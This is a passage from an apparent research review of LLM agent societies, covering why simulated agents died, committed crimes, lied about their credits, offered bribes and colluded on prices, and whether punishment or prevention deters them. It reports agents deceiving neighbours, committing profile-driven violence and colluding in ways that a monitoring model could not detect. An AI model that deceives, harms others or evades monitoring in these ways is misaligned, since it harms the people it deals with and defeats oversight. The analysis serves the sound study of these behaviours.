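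A researcher could settle much of this from the logs. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' claims of poverty against a ledger that timestamps every gift, theft and grant, and the engine reports an agent's balance when the agent recharges or steals. With these records, the researcher could reconstruct the last thirty hours of each of the 27 agents that died in the original five towns. An agent that died with a credit and its home open died of neglect. For one that died with nothing, the researcher could add back whatever thieves had taken and see whether the agent could have afforded another recharge. A failed attempt to enter a burning home would point to arson.

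To test whether violence distracts agents from recharging, the researcher could compare how long each agent waited to recharge after an attack with how long it waited in quieter periods. If violence makes agents forget, the delays should grow after attacks, and frequent victims should die earlier than neighbours who were left alone. Data from Gemini's town would show whether its agents kept recharging on time under similar attacks, and data from GPT-5-mini's town would show how quickly agents stop recharging when hardly anyone attacks them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not publish such an analysis, so their statement about the original deaths establishes how the agents died but not why.

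Even good logs might be misleading, because thieves may pick victims who are rich or careless. An experiment would avoid this problem by running the same town in four versions, with theft and arson either possible or blocked, and with recharging either automatic or left to the agents. If most deaths come from neglected upkeep, automatic recharging should save most agents whether or not crime is possible. If agents die because theft leaves them unable to pay for recharging, blocking theft should save them, but automatic recharging won't, because it still costs a credit. The first two CoordX studies come close to this design, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues also raised the rewards for crime from the first study to the second, so we can't attribute the difference in deaths to recharging alone.

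## Whether crime comes from the model, the instructions or the incentives

Neglected upkeep may explain why Grok's agents died, but it doesn't explain why they punched and robbed one another first. The cause could be the underlying model, the instructions in the prompt and role profiles, or the rewards for crime in their world. An operator who doesn't know which it is might waste effort changing the wrong one.

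### What the agents were told

Akkil and colleagues gave every agent tools for punching, theft and arson to create moral dilemmas, and included a warning in each tool's description. The theft tool's description calls stealing a criminal act and says that the victim and anyone nearby will know who did it. The punching tool's description says that assault is illegal and "may result in consequences", although nobody in the town enforced the law. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme crime, to be used only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Because this describes the kind of character who would commit arson, an agent with a grudge could take it as permission.

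The rule on threats is less clear. The prompt passage that awards Influence for hugs and punches also lists intimidation as a way to assert "social dominance", but it describes only physical violence as criminal. The paper prints no ban on threats, so an agent that intimidated a neighbour may not have broken any rule it was given.

Some role profiles went further. Anchor's instructions are to "manufacture productive conflict", and they list physical confrontations among the methods. Blackbox's are to trade, expose or weaponise information and to "take what you can". Flora may use credits to destabilise rivals, while Lovely is meant to be the town's memory and conscience. On the project's public code page, Akkil and colleagues summarise the same roles much more mildly, saying that Anchor "sparks honest debate" and Blackbox uncovers hidden patterns.

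According to Live Science, the researchers attribute the crimes to the length of the run, which gave agents time to develop distinct personalities. That can't explain the fighting in Grok's town, which began within hours. The profiles had also given the agents distinct personalities before their first turn.

### One profile, most of the crime

The best evidence that crime comes from the instructions is from CoordX World, where all ten agents ran on the same Grok model. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' second study, one agent, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 recorded crimes (90 per cent). In the third, it committed 233 of 272 (86 per cent).

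In the 21 of the second study's 26 runs where crime was possible, Anchor averaged about 39 crimes per run, while each of the other nine agents averaged about one every two runs. All ten had the same model, tools and rewards, so these can't explain a difference of roughly eighty to one. Luck can't either, because the same agent stood out across so many runs. The obvious cause is Anchor's profile, which was the main difference between Anchor and the others.

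Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that crime in their simulated town came more from the agents' profiles than from the expected gain. They don't count it as a failure of the model, because the crimes were moves in a game. This is fair to Grok, which followed its instructions to seek physical confrontations. But they also point out that the other parties in a shared world don't control an agent's prompt. If one operator gives an agent a profile like Anchor's, the others have to deal with the result, whether or not the model is to blame.

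With one model and one openly combative profile, the study can't show whether another model would have followed the same instructions.

### The same profile on other models

In Emergence World, Anchor had an almost identical profile, but other models acted on it very differently. In Claude's town, Anchor committed no crimes in fifteen days. On the first day it proposed a law requiring all public research claims to be testable, a peaceful way to challenge neighbours who agree too easily.

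In the mixed town, where Anchor ran on Gemini, it committed only three violations, far fewer than Flora or Mira on the same model. Yet neither Flora's profile, which is about the economy, nor Mira's, which asks for trust tests and social experiments, mentions violence. If the profile alone determined behavior, Anchor should have been the worst of the three. Anchor had fewer chances to offend, since its violation rate implies only about 500 actions, compared with about 1,500 for Flora and 3,300 for Mira, but its rate was also the lowest.

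Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's violations depend on its model rather than its role. Their example is the agent Kade, whose violation rate was 0.07 per cent on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6 per cent on Grok in the all-Grok town. But Kade's neighbours changed along with its model, and several in the all-Grok town were violent from the first day, so this comparison can't separate the model's effect from the neighbours'. Comparing Kade across the two single-model towns has the same problem, because every neighbour changes there too.

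Kade's profile calls for wagers and controversial laws, not violence, yet its crime rate in Grok's town was close to the town's average of 4.6 per cent. Crime there seems to have been spread over many roles, while in CoordX World one role committed nearly all of it. Perhaps the older version of Grok in the original town turned violent in most roles, and the newer one in CoordX World did so mainly when its profile called for conflict, but the two worlds differ in too many other ways to be sure.

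Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite Project Swap, an Anthropic experiment with agents that traded on people's behalf, in which the model affected the outcome more than the instructions did. This result is weaker evidence about crime than about bargaining, because instructions on how to haggle are very different from an explicit request for physical confrontations.

### What crime paid

Most crimes in the original towns brought offenders little reward. For the mixed town, the paper counts 24 thefts, 55 arsons and 158 other offences, mostly physical attacks and threats. Only the thefts, a tenth of the total, earned the offender any credits. The prompt offered no reward for arson, and agents could earn Influence legally with hugs.

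Hyland-Wood and colleagues rewarded crime in their second study. A punch or a threat now earned 80 points of Influence, and a theft could take up to 40 credits. A hug earned less Influence than a crime did, and Influence also set the wage for a work shift. To test whether Influence was driving the crime, they switched off its effects in six runs and compared each with a matching run that had them on. Without these effects, crime was lower in three pairs and higher in three. Anchor's share of the crimes hardly changed. Subtracting the published totals shows that it committed 175 of the 199 crimes in the six runs without the effects, or 88 per cent.

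This test could easily have missed a real effect. Under one of the test's two rules, runs with Influence on had anywhere from 2 to 123 crimes, so six pairs could reveal only a very large difference. The test also covered only Influence, not the credits a thief gains.

Other figures from the same project suggest that rewards did matter. Before the second study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues planned to try three sizes of reward and keep the smallest that produced at least ten crimes per game day. They ended up with the largest. Towns without enforcement averaged about 13 crimes per game day, up from about 4 in the first study, which had no such rewards. Automatic recharging may explain part of the increase, because it kept more agents alive to commit crimes and to be victims of them. The evidence that Anchor's profile made it the main offender is therefore much stronger than the evidence that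 rewards made no difference.

### Separating the three causes

Most likely, a profile gives an agent an aim and the model determines how the agent pursues it. Given the same request for conflict, Claude's Anchor wrote a law and Grok's Anchor threatened people. Knowing only the profile or only the model would not have been enough to predict both results. Gemini fits this account less well, because its worst offenders had no request for violence in their profiles. A feud that starts by chance may explain some of their behavior.

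A crossed experiment, which tests every combination of model, instructions and incentives, could separate their effects. The researcher would vary one agent and keep its nine neighbours on the same model and profiles throughout, which avoids the problem with the Kade comparison. The agent would run on Claude, Gemini or Grok. Its profile would be Anchor's, Anchor's without the words about physical confrontations, or Lovely's. Crime would either earn a reward or earn nothing. Five runs of each of the 18 combinations would make 90 runs, slightly fewer than the 95 that Hyland-Wood and colleagues completed.

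Let G and C be the agent's average number of crimes per run on Grok and on Claude, with either Anchor's profile or Lovely's. The interaction between model and profile is then

(G_Anchor − G_Lovely) − (C_Anchor − C_Lovely)

If the result is close to zero, Anchor's profile adds the same number of crimes on both models, and an operator can judge profiles and models separately. If it is large and positive, the profile is dangerous mainly on Grok. The existing results suggest the second case, because Anchor committed far more crimes than any other agent in CoordX World, while nobody in Claude's town committed any. But the figures come from different worlds, so they can't go directly into the formula.

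Testing the edited profile would show how much the crime depends on a few words. If removing those words ended the crime, rewriting the profile would be an easy remedy. If Grok's agent kept attacking people even with Lovely's profile, the model would be the main problem. If crime fell with every combination of model and profile once it was no longer rewarded, the reward would matter for all of them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues recommend repeating their studies with other models and with more than one offending profile.

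### How to count a crime

These comparisons depend on the counts, which for the mixed town range from 237 in the paper to 352 in the company post by Akkil and colleagues. Gizmodo repeated the higher figure and said that the experiment didn't seem to define a crime.

The paper defines crime as a successful punch, theft or arson. The project's code page also lists intimidation, so the higher figure might include threats that the lower one leaves out. But the lower figure includes at least one threat, Kade's message to Flora, so the paper doesn't keep to its definition.

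The paper gives two figures for Flora's arsons, one twice the other, but that doesn't explain the gap between the totals of 237 and 352 either. Even if every agent's arson count were half the true number, correcting the counts would raise the lower total only to 292. The main finding about the mixed town still holds, because Flora and Mira's 216 crimes would make up 61 per cent of the larger total even if they had committed none of the missing 115.

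Akkil and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash screen all 70,489 of the agents' actions in batches of fifty, which produced a third, even higher set of figures. Gemini flagged failed attempts and mentions of crimes as well as crimes themselves, so an agent that stole once and then noted the theft in its memory could produce two violations. According to the company's post, crime in the mixed town levelled off after 8 April, but Gemini flagged another 190 actions from after that date, possibly because the survivors were writing about earlier crimes.

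| Town | Crimes, company's count | Classifier flags, all kinds | Flags for deception | Confirmed lies | False pleas of poverty among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 29 | 29 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemini | 683 | 1,018 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Grok | 183 | 414 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 600 | 28 | 12 | 7 |

The choice of measure even changes which town looks best behaved. Claude's has the fewest crimes, but GPT-5-mini's has the fewest flags.

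### Lies that the ledger can check

In most of the lies that Akkil and colleagues confirmed, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits, was about to shut down and needed one credit, when the ledger showed that it still had credits.

Incentives explain this plea better than they explain the violence. Asking costs almost nothing, a gift can pay for a recharge, and agents lied this way in every town except GPT-5-mini's. Neighbours may have been able to spot the lie, because each agent's prompt shows a credit bracket beside every other resident's name, but it is unclear how precise the brackets were.

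The wording of the rules may also have mattered. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the acts the town prohibited, but elsewhere they say such lies broke no explicit rule. The prompt, constitution and tool descriptions printed in the paper contain no sentence against lying. The prompt explicitly called theft illegal, and Claude's agents never stole, but they did lie about money. They may have been following the written rules rather than a general standard of honesty.

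Claude's agents made 18 false pleas and Grok's made four, largely because Claude's town lasted longer. Claude's ten agents lived for fifteen days, or 150 agent-days, and made about 0.12 false pleas per agent per day. Grok's four came from at most about 40 agent-days, a rate of at least 0.10, so the totals don't show that Claude's agents lied more readily. There were also fewer separate deceptions than false pleas, because a plea to five neighbours counts five times. Akkil and colleagues estimate that all 29 flags in Claude's town came from about six episodes.

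The other 11 flags in that town came from two experiments, declared in advance, in which agents planned to spread false claims and measure how the population responded. In one, Anvil told Spark to publish a false claim as a blog or billboard post. Akkil and colleagues set these cases aside because counting them depends on how one defines a violation. Excluding them is defensible, since the agents had announced the experiments and the town's laws on falsifiability rewarded such tests. But those laws, which the agents had made to promote truth, also gave them a reason to lie, and residents who believed the false posts were still deceived.

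The classifier made many mistakes in the other towns. In the mixed town, only 12 of its 28 deception flags were confirmed. Seven were false alarms, and the other nine could not be settled from the records. Some of the false alarms were honest accusations. In Gemini's town, an agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, and the classifier labeled this a fabrication, although the logs showed that Anvil had done both.

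A confirmed falsehood may not be a lie. In the mixed town, Genome tried to send a credit, but the transfer failed for lack of funds. Two seconds later, Genome said it had sent the credit. The log shows that the statement was false, but not that Genome had noticed the failure. The paper's breakdown of confirmed lies by model also has a small error. It lists ten from Gemini-run agents and three from Grok-run agents, but gives the total as twelve.

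The classifier must have missed some lies too. It received at most 300 characters of detail about each action, and when a request to it failed, the software recorded all fifty actions in the batch as innocent. One of the towns it classified ran on a model from its own family, Gemini, which could have made it more lenient there.

### Why the bribes came to nothing

Agents often offered corrupt deals but almost never completed them. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five to pay someone to harm a third party. Akkil and colleagues looked for payments followed by the promised act and found no completed bribe in any town. Either the payment never arrived, or the recipient returned it or did something else. Claude's town could not have had a completed bribe by definition, because one required a crime and nobody there committed any.

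They counted two vote deals as completed, but neither was a clear purchase. In Grok's town, Flora and Genome voted for each other's proposals without exchanging any credits. In the mixed town, an agent received credits for its vote, then returned them and said its support was "not for sale".

The agents had no way to make such deals binding, so a seller could take the money and vote as it liked, or a buyer could refuse to pay after the vote. The contracts in *CoopEval* solved this problem by guaranteeing payment. Many of Grok's agents may also have been too poor to pay, or may have made an offer and never called the payment tool. Akkil and colleagues don't test these explanations, and some of the bribes might have succeeded with a reliable way to pay on delivery, so their failure is poor evidence that the agents had scruples.

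## Whether punishment keeps order among agents

Nobody punished the agents of Emergence World for their crimes, so it is unclear from their record whether a real penalty would have stopped the fighting. An operator can try to keep order by punishing violations after they happen (deterrence) or by making them impossible to carry out (prevention). Software can prevent only the violations it can recognise in advance. It can block a tool for stealing, but it can't easily stop two pricing agents from keeping their prices high, because each price is legal by itself. An operator may have to rely on punishment for violations of that kind, and it is uncertain whether agents respond to it.

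### When a crime pays

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. Someone who weighs gains against losses will commit a crime when

g > p · F

Here g is the gain from the crime, p is the chance of punishment and F is the penalty, so p · F is the expected penalty. A crime is punished only if an agent reports it and the report succeeds, so p = r · q, where r is the share of crimes that agents report and q is the share of reports that end in proof.

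Hyland-Wood and colleagues applied this condition to intimidation in CoordX World. An agent gained 80 points of Influence by threatening a neighbour and lost 210 if someone proved it. Agents reported about a third of crimes. Where proof depended on witnesses, a report of intimidation succeeded 48.6 per cent of the time, so the expected loss was 0.33 × 0.486 × 210, or about 34 points. Where the software kept a signed record that settled every case, the expected loss was 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points. An agent could therefore expect a net gain from intimidation of about 46 points with witnesses and 11 with signed records.

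Intimidation breaks even when the chance of punishment is 80/210, or about 0.38. To reach that chance, agents would have had to report 38 per cent of crimes with certain proof, instead of 33 per cent, and 78 per cent with witness proof. If the reporting rate stayed at 33 per cent, a higher penalty could in theory also make intimidation unprofitable. It would have to be just above 242 with certain proof and about 500 with witness proof. The conclusion that crime was still profitable therefore depends on the penalty the researchers chose.

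### Punishment in CoordX World

The second CoordX study compared four rules, with five runs of three game days under each. One rule left crime unpunished. Two allowed crimes but punished the offender after a proven report. Under the "witness proof" rule, the software accepted valid reports at random, with a probability taken from police figures for New South Wales. Under the "certain proof" rule, it accepted every valid report. Under the fourth rule, the software blocked every forbidden act.

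Agents could file a report only at the police station, and few victims went there. Hyland-Wood and colleagues considered this an unfair test of deterrence, so in their third study they let agents report from anywhere. They reran the two forms of punishment, again five times each, for two game days.

| Study and rule | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports | Proven reports per 100 crimes |
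|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second: no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second: punishment, witness proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 | 6 |
| Second: punishment, certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Second: forbidden acts refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Third: punishment, witness proof | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 | 14 |
| Third: punishment, certain proof | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 | 31 |

In the second study, the towns with punishment had more crime than the towns without it. This is poor evidence that punishment causes crime, because single runs under the certain-proof rule ranged from 2 to 123 crimes. It is also poor evidence about the effect of certain punishment. Victims reported so few crimes under the certain-proof rule that it punished a smaller share of them than the witness-proof rule did.

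When agents could report crimes from anywhere, the share of crimes reported rose from 16 to 32 per cent with witness proof and from 4 to 33 per cent with certain proof. The towns with certain proof then had less crime in four of the five pairs of runs. Even so, fewer than 38 per cent of crimes led to punishment under either rule, so by Becker's condition a calculating agent would have kept committing crimes.

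The totals mostly reflect Anchor, whose profile calls for physical confrontations. Without Anchor, punishment looks much more effective. In the second study, the other nine agents committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witness proof and 9 with certain proof. The counts followed the same order in the third study, at 28 and 11.

The punishments themselves probably didn't restrain these agents, though. In the second study they committed fewer crimes under certain proof, even though punishment was rarer there. From the second study to the third, the chance of punishment more than doubled under both rules, yet the other agents' crimes per game day rose from 1.2 to 2.8 with witness proof and from 0.6 to 1.1 with certain proof. The prompt may better explain the difference between the rules, because it truthfully told agents that a reported crime "is always proven" under certain proof and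 "may be proven" under witness proof. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. If the announcement reduced crime, the threat of punishment mattered more than its use, at least for agents with little inclination to offend. The counts are small enough that chance could also explain much of the pattern.

### The offender who kept going

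Punishment had no visible effect on Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 penalties in the third study. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. The same agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 penalties. Seven of the other eight penalties came in the last two hours of a run, which left little time for another crime.

In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, which its profile asked for. Becker's condition assumes that F is a loss to the offender. If an agent doesn't mind the penalty, raising the chance of punishment won't deter it, and if the agent welcomes the attention, punishment may even encourage more crime. Influence was also a poor choice of penalty, because switching off its effects had made no clear difference to crime. An agent that doesn't commit crimes to gain Influence is unlikely to stop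 for fear of losing it.

Offenders sometimes committed crimes against the agents that had reported them. In the second study, there were 28 such crimes after proven reports under witness proof and 33 under certain proof. In the third study, there were 15 and 17. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe these crimes as retribution, but some may have been ordinary feuding. They made up about 12 per cent of all crimes in the towns with punishment. Anchor had nine neighbours, so each would be the victim of about 11 per cent of its crimes if it chose victims at random. The published totals don't show whether Anchor committed fewer crimes against the same agents before they reported it.

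This is a narrow test because it used one model, had one dominant offender and ran for only two or three days at a time. It shows that fines can fail against an agent instructed to seek conflict. It is much weaker evidence about populations where many agents commit crimes, or about slower penalties such as a lost reputation or a vote to expel the offender, which had little time to take effect.

### What prevention achieves

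The table shows zero crimes under the strict rule because a crime counted only if the software carried it out, and under that rule the software carried out none. The result shows that the software worked, but not that the agents had become more peaceful. In the second study, Anchor still made 36 of the 37 attempts that the software refused.

Prevention also covers only the acts on its list. In one run of the first study, the software allowed a limited amount of intimidation, and the agents switched to punching once they reached the limit. Agents could also still insult or mislead one another with the ordinary speech tools. The strict rule removed four of the town's 39 tools, all of them criminal by definition, so honest agents lost almost nothing. In a real business, the same tool may have both good and bad uses, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure what honest agents would lose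 if software restricted it. They added in their fourth study that a central enforcer protects everyone only as long as it is honest.

### Threats on paper

Other researchers have found that language models respond strongly to the threat of punishment. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model the profiles of 10,000 invented people, including their age, income, drug use and contact with gangs. The model chose how each person would respond to a single temptation. In one scene, someone who craves luxury sees a handbag they can't afford and can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. In the other scenes, the person could hit a stranger with a bottle in a bar or accept money for sex.

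The researchers described the likely punishment at six levels of severity. For theft, level 0 meant no legal consequences, level 2 a few months in jail, level 3 one to two years in prison and level 5 more than seven years. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, crime was highest at level 0 and fell as the punishment became harsher. At level 3 and above, no agent committed a crime in any of the three scenes.

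This looks like the opposite of the result for Anchor, but the two experiments gave the models different tasks. *Law in Silico* told the model that it was a character simulation system and asked for the person's most likely behaviour. The result therefore shows that the model predicts that prison deters people, not that a fine would deter an agent pursuing its own goals. Each simulated person also decided only once, so none chose again after being punished. The descriptions varied the severity of the consequences but didn't give the chance of being caught, so the experiment can't compare severity with certainty. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research on people that suggests certainty deters more.

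A second experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to an agent society. A company agent tried to maximise its profit over four simulated months while three workers tried to protect their pay, hours and safety. When lawmakers raised the penalty for one kind of exploitation, the company recalculated and switched to another that the law didn't yet cover, much as the agents in CoordX World moved from threats to punches.

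The workers' welfare score averaged 69.6 when suing carried a fee and counted as absence from work, compared with 74.7 when suing was free. This difference is only suggestive, because each setting had only six runs and welfare varied by more than this within each setting. It fits the CoordX finding that victims report less when reporting takes effort.

### Agents seldom punish one another

So far, the software has imposed the penalties. In many human groups, members punish cheats themselves and bear the burden of doing so. This creates a second dilemma, because everyone benefits when someone punishes a cheat, but each member would rather leave that burden to others.

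In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would take on that cost. Seven agents played fifteen rounds of a public goods game. In each round they chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to put into that group's pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, as in Seyedin and colleagues' game. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token either to take three from another member or to give another member one.

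A small amount of punishment could have made free-riding unprofitable. If all seven agents are in the same group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gives up its share of what they would have earned in the pool, 20 × 1.6/7, or about 4.6 tokens, so it gains about 15.4 tokens by free-riding. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, which is more than it gained.

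The agents hardly used this option:

| Players | Rounds spent in the group with sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |

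People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Llama's agents contributed as much as people did but almost never punished anyone, so their success is better evidence for cooperative habits or rewards than for deterrence.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that reasoning models often avoided the group with sanctions and free-rode. o1-mini did this, and its agents' stated reason was that contributing nothing maximised their own payoff. But o3-mini at medium reasoning effort joined the group with sanctions in every round and still contributed little more than half its tokens, so joining a group that can punish evidently does not ensure full contribution. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

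Two papers add to the doubts about peer punishment among agents. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties for an overseer or the software to impose, but never a rule that had an agent pay to punish another. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents in a public goods game could pay to punish one another after seeing the contributions, but the results differed from those of people in the same game. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it dealt out in the next, so these agents showed no sign of retaliating.

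In the donor game that Vallinder and Hughes ran over many generations, however, costly punishment helped one model's population keep cooperating. Graduated sanctions, which Ostrom found in long-lived commons, remain largely untested among agents that choose freely whether to offend. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a set of rules, including increasing penalties, for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. No agent reached the first penalty in 500 rounds, partly because a reputation system had already reduced the influence of those that misbehaved.

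### Courts, fines and mediators in a market

Ng and Shen (2026) directly compare punishment with prevention in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. They built a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each instructed to maximise its own gain. Each agent could produce only one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. Agents therefore had to barter, but an agent could accept a trade, take the other side's goods and deliver nothing.

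The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight arrangements. To put it under pressure, the researchers added programs that always cheated: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. Each score below is the average honest agent's total gain.

| Arrangement | How it deals with cheating | First 50 rounds, no added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carries out both sides of a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
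| Choice of partners | Agents cut links to cheats | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Warns, fines and finally suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Fixed penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Shows each agent's record | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | Fines after a victim's complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | Agents pay to punish | 189 | 685 |

The mediator prevented cheating when both traders handed it their goods, and it was free to use. It was the only arrangement in which honest agents' earnings rose every period as the number of cheats grew.

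The court did badly even though victims should have gained from complaining. A victim spent 1 point to file a complaint and received 3 if it won, and the judge could check the public record of trades. Ng and Shen suggest that the fee and the fines for false complaints put victims off, and that agents in the market with peer sanctions left the punishing to others. This would explain why the two arrangements failed to help, but not why they did harm. A market with an unused court should do about as well as one with no court. Both markets also fell far behind in the first 50 rounds, before the added cheats arrived. Perhaps the extra options distracted agents from trading, or agents punished one another more than the explanation implies, which would have done harm because each point spent on peer sanctions destroyed three more.

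Contracts were the best arrangement in *CoopEval* but did worse than talk alone here. Agents breached 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, although the penalty of 6 points was twice the value of a traded unit. One possible reason is that the penalty was the same for every contract, so an agent could still gain by cheating on a large one. Signing was also slow, and agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts compared with 12,563 when they could only talk.

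Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment. Each arrangement had only one run. The gap between the mediator and the court is still large enough to take seriously, but the regulator's small lead over talk alone could easily be chance. The regulator also did far better than the court, and it needed no complaints because it watched every trade itself.

### Penalties against collusion

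The best evidence that punishment can work comes from a market with automatic detection. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms decide how much of each of two goods to produce. Firms run by language models tend to divide such a market, each taking one good, which keeps prices high without any agreement. The researchers compared firms under no rules, firms whose prompts banned collusion, and firms facing published penalties. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs, with 90 runs under each condition.

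In the third condition, software checked the market's public figures every round for signs of division. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and could finally suspend it. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn relief from the fines. The design follows Becker's condition in reverse. Collusion stops paying when

p · S ≥ Δπ

where S is the expected penalty after detection and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose the software fines a firm every round at the lowest rate. The firm keeps 65 per cent of its profit, so colluding pays only if it raises profits by more than 54 per cent. At the 75 per cent rate, it would have to quadruple them.

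Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent with the written ban and 5.6 per cent with penalties. Average collusion fell under penalties in all six model combinations. The software imposed 427 fines in total, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty, so the threat alone did not achieve this reduction. Unlike Anchor, these firms had instructions to maximise profit, fines reduced that profit, and no victim had to report them.

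The size of the improvement is less certain. The software looked for the same kinds of market pattern that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms may partly have learned to stay below its thresholds. Total profits fell by only 16 per cent compared with no rules, and the fines may account for some of that drop. The firms also received notices explaining what the software was monitoring and how to recover, which may have helped them regardless of any fear of fines.

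The form of the penalty also matters. The economist Joseph Harrington showed in a 2005 model of cartels that a fixed fine doesn't lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, because once firms have decided to collude, raising the price doesn't increase the fine. Damages that grow with the harm make each further price rise more expensive. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, applied this idea to two firms running on DeepSeek-V3.1. Under a prompt that stressed long-run profit, 76 per cent of the runs without regulation ended with prices above the competitive benchmark. A warning in the prompt lowered prices only partly, while damages brought them close to the benchmark. Garra built the expected damages into the firms' payoffs, so the measure worked more like a tax on high prices than an occasional punishment.

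Punishment also depends on evidence. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), pricing agents running on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude even when prompted not to, and another language model couldn't identify from their reasoning which ones the researchers had steered towards collusion. A penalty that requires proof of intent would miss such agents. A penalty based on market figures could still catch them, though it might also punish firms whose prices are high for lawful reasons.

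Penalties could also fall on the operators who deploy agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes how an Australian court fined two waste companies for fixing prices and barred their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. A fine left Anchor's instructions unchanged, but an operator facing a similar penalty could rewrite them.

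## Whether agents can write laws that save them from scarcity

Punishment and prevention can stop an agent from taking too much, but neither helps a group whose fair shares are too small to live on. If five agents need 7 fish each and divide 28 fish equally, each gets 5.6 and all of them starve. Such a group needs savings, outside help or fewer members. Rehm tested whether agents would find one of these solutions in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the GovSim fishery in which the agents write their own laws.

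### How the agents make law

Five agents running on the same model fish for up to twelve rounds. After each harvest they talk, and each may propose one law, written as a Python function. A law can cap catches, take back any excess, move resources between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove members from the fishery.

The sandbox test, run on a copy of the world, rejects laws that create resources from nothing or cap an agent's catch below what it needs to live. The law's author gets two chances to fix the problem. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority stays in force until the agents amend or repeal it.

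Three votes are therefore enough to expel a member, while the towns of Akkil and colleagues required 70 per cent. Rehm's agents also have more at stake than those in a drafting exercise such as *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), where agents write a constitution for AI agents and raise matters such as replication and self-modification. Rehm's agents can starve if they pass a bad law, and they can lose their place even under a good one.

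### Three lakes

Five agents need 35 fish per round, or 420 over twelve rounds. The lake always starts full at 100 fish and can replace a catch of half its capacity. Rehm varied only what happened to the lake's capacity.

When fish are plentiful, it stays at 100. The lake yields 50 fish per round, and the agents only have to avoid taking too many or too few.

Under strain, capacity falls by up to 15 per round until it reaches 65. The yield is half the capacity, so it is 50, 42.5 and 35 in the first three rounds and 32.5 in each of the other nine, for a total of exactly 420. That is enough for all five agents to live, but only if they save the early surplus.

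Under fatal scarcity, capacity falls to 56 and the yield to 28, which feeds exactly four agents. The same sum now gives 379.5, which is 40.5 less than five agents need. Agents can catch somewhat more while the lake is shrinking, because the smaller lake couldn't hold those fish anyway. But even perfect planners who saved all the extra fish would be 11 short in the last round.

Waiting makes the shortage much worse. If the lake's capacity has shrunk to 56 and it is full, and all five agents keep eating, the stock before each harvest falls from 56 to 42 to 14. Catching half the stock feeds four agents at 56, three at 42 and one at 14, so a group that could have survived by losing one member has to lose four if it waits two rounds.

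Rehm also tried fatal scarcity with a treasury that started with 100 units. Covering a gap of 7 units for twelve rounds takes 84 units, so the treasury could keep everyone alive with 16 left over, provided the agents kept the lake full. The treasury released nothing until the agents passed a law requiring it to.

### What the laws achieved

Rehm used eight models, two from each of four families: Claude 4.5 (Haiku and Sonnet), GPT-5.4 (Nano and Mini), Qwen 3.5 (122B and Flash) and Mistral (Large 3 and Small 4). Each model played every condition five times, for a total of 40 runs and 200 agents per condition. The main measure is the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without any agent starving. Expulsion doesn't count as starvation, so a group that votes out four members can still succeed. The last column, calculated from Rehm's averages, shows how many agents were left.

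| Lake | Who makes law | Lasted without starvation | Lasted with at least one agent | Agents left, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | Nobody | 52.5% | 72.5% | 125 |
| Plenty | Majority | 75.0% | 85.0% | 159 |
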